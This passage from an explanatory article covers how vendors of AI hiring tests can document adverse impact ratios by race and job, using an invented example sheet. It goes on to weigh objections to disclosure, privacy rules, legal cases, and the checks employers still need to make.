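| Agents | White | 7,000 | 4,340 (62%) | | |
| Agents | Black | 2,800 | 1,540 (55%) | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Agents | Hispanic | 1,400 | 826 (59%) | 0.95 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Team leaders | White | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | | |
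| Team leaders | Black | 200 | 48 (24%) | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Team leaders | Hispanic | 100 | 42 (42%) | 0.95 | 0.75 to 1.21 |
| Both jobs | White | 8,000 | 4,780 (60%) | | |
| Both jobs | Black | 3,000 | 1,588 (53%) | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Both jobs | Hispanic | 1,500 | 868 (58%) | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.01 |

A real sheet would have the same rows for men and women, and for each racial group by sex.

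The vendor could have based its bare claim on the pooled ratio for Black applicants, which is 0.89 with or without the team leaders because they are only 200 of the 3,000. It could equally have used a trial with 60 volunteers that found no significant difference. The buyer can't tell which, so it learns almost nothing about its own applicants.

From the documented claim, it can answer several questions:

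| Buyer's question | Answer from the sheet |
| --- | --- |
| What ratio should we expect for Black applicants to agent jobs in Ohio? | About 0.89, if our pass mark and applicants are similar |
| What if only 20% of White applicants can pass? | About 0.77 |
| Can we use the test for team leaders? | Expect adverse impact against Black applicants, and prepare to justify the test or choose another |
| Is it safe for Hispanic applicants to team leader jobs? | Unclear, because 0.95 rests on 100 people |
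| What about warehouse jobs in Texas? | The vendor has no evidence |

The second answer comes from the pass rates for agents, which imply a d of 0.18 if scores are normally distributed. The buyer would do better to ask how many people in each group pass at its own cutoff score.

Race is unknown for 5,000 applicants, or 28% of the total, which is a weakness. Their pass rate of 55% is close to the 58% for the three groups in the table, which is mildly reassuring. If they have the same racial mix as the others, and the Black applicants among them pass ten percentage points less often than those who stated their race, the pooled ratio would be about 0.84. It could be lower if Black applicants were much more likely to leave the question blank.

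### Objections to disclosure

An employer may not want rivals or lawyers to learn its pass rates. A vendor can report by job and region without naming anyone, as in the invented sheet. Each cell should cover at least three employers, because with only two, either could subtract its own figures to find the other's. Grouping hides some low ratios, so the vendor should also publish the number of positions that fell below 0.8, which does not identify any client. The vendor can show serious buyers more detail under a confidentiality agreement.

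Pass rates for small groups can reveal individual results. If one Native American woman applied for a job and the table gives her group's pass rate as zero, her colleagues can tell that she failed. The vendor can leave out groups of fewer than, say, ten people, but it must also check that readers can't work out the missing figures from the totals. If a table lists 210 applicants in total and 202 in the groups shown, the missing group has eight, and a reader may be able to find how many of them passed by the same subtraction. Combining several years of results is often better than leaving a group out. The vendor should name any groups it leaves out, because a buyer may otherwise assume the missing figures are good.

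Privacy law also affects how a vendor learns applicants' race. The ICO treats even a guessed ethnicity as sensitive data that needs a legal basis. It gives an example of good practice in which a vendor of game-based tests sent candidates an optional survey after the assessment and added the answers to anonymous profiles. The vendor set aside the profiles of people who did not respond for a separate check on accuracy and bias.

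Documenting the test version, pass mark, dates and exclusions costs a vendor little because it already knows them, and it can count passes by group in a spreadsheet. The expensive part is testing enough real applicants and asking them about race and sex. Cost is a concern for much of the industry, since 14 of the 18 vendors in the 2019 review had 50 or fewer employees. A small vendor that can't afford this testing can make a smaller claim for free, such as "we have tried the test on 300 paid volunteers and have no results for applicants", though it may lose some sales.

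Small vendors also build on other companies' AI models and may be unable to describe the training data, as several vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues. That is a fair reason to leave out the training data, but vendors should still report pass rates, because those come from their own test-takers.

Legal risk is a harder objection to answer. A published adverse impact ratio of 0.55 would help a rejected applicant for team leader sue, and would encourage the employer to buy a different test, so vendors with poor results have a good reason to publish nothing.

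Publishing nothing, or only a slogan, also carries legal risks. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) mentions American Civil Liberties Union complaints alleging that the vendor Aon engaged in unfair and deceptive practices that discriminate by race and disability. *Pramana* (2026) summarises *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court treated the software company as a possible "agent" of the employers that use its software and conditionally certified a nationwide age discrimination case. Neither the complaints nor the ruling establishes that either vendor discriminated. But a vendor can no longer assume that only its clients will have to defend a test, and a narrow claim supported by figures seems easier to defend than "no adverse impact".

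A vendor can also reduce the risk by giving results to buyers privately or by opening its records to independent researchers, who can publish the share of positions with adverse impact without naming clients. Bommasani and colleagues found problems in the pymetrics data that the company's published averages did not show. Such access depends on the vendor's consent, but large employers could make it a condition of purchase. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly recommend that governments follow up on vendors' forms with discussion, independent audits and pilot projects.

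### What the employer must still check

An employer must first recognise that it is using such a test. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Many did not realise that their hiring tools counted as automated decision-making, and so lacked safeguards such as bias monitoring, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

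Even a vendor that documents everything on the list knows little about its client's hiring. It does not see the people who read the advertisement and decided not to apply, and it often does not know whom the employer rejected before the test or hired after it. The employer has to count applicants at each of those stages and compare their jobs, education, language and region with those on the vendor's sheet. It also has to choose a pass mark it can justify for the job and, if its own results show adverse impact, gather evidence that the test relates to the work.

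The ICO recommends that employers ask for test results and evidence of what the vendor did about any problems, and find out where the vendor got the personal data it uses to check for bias. It has published a list of key questions for buyers (2024). Its auditors found that some vendors had used vague contracts to try to pass all responsibility for data protection to the employer, so the contract should state who collects data on applicants' race and sex and who calculates the ratios.

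The contract should also require the vendor to announce each new version of the test before using it on the employer's applicants, and to give the employer its applicants' test records, including scores and unfinished attempts. The employer needs those records to compare its applicants' impact ratio with the one on the sheet.
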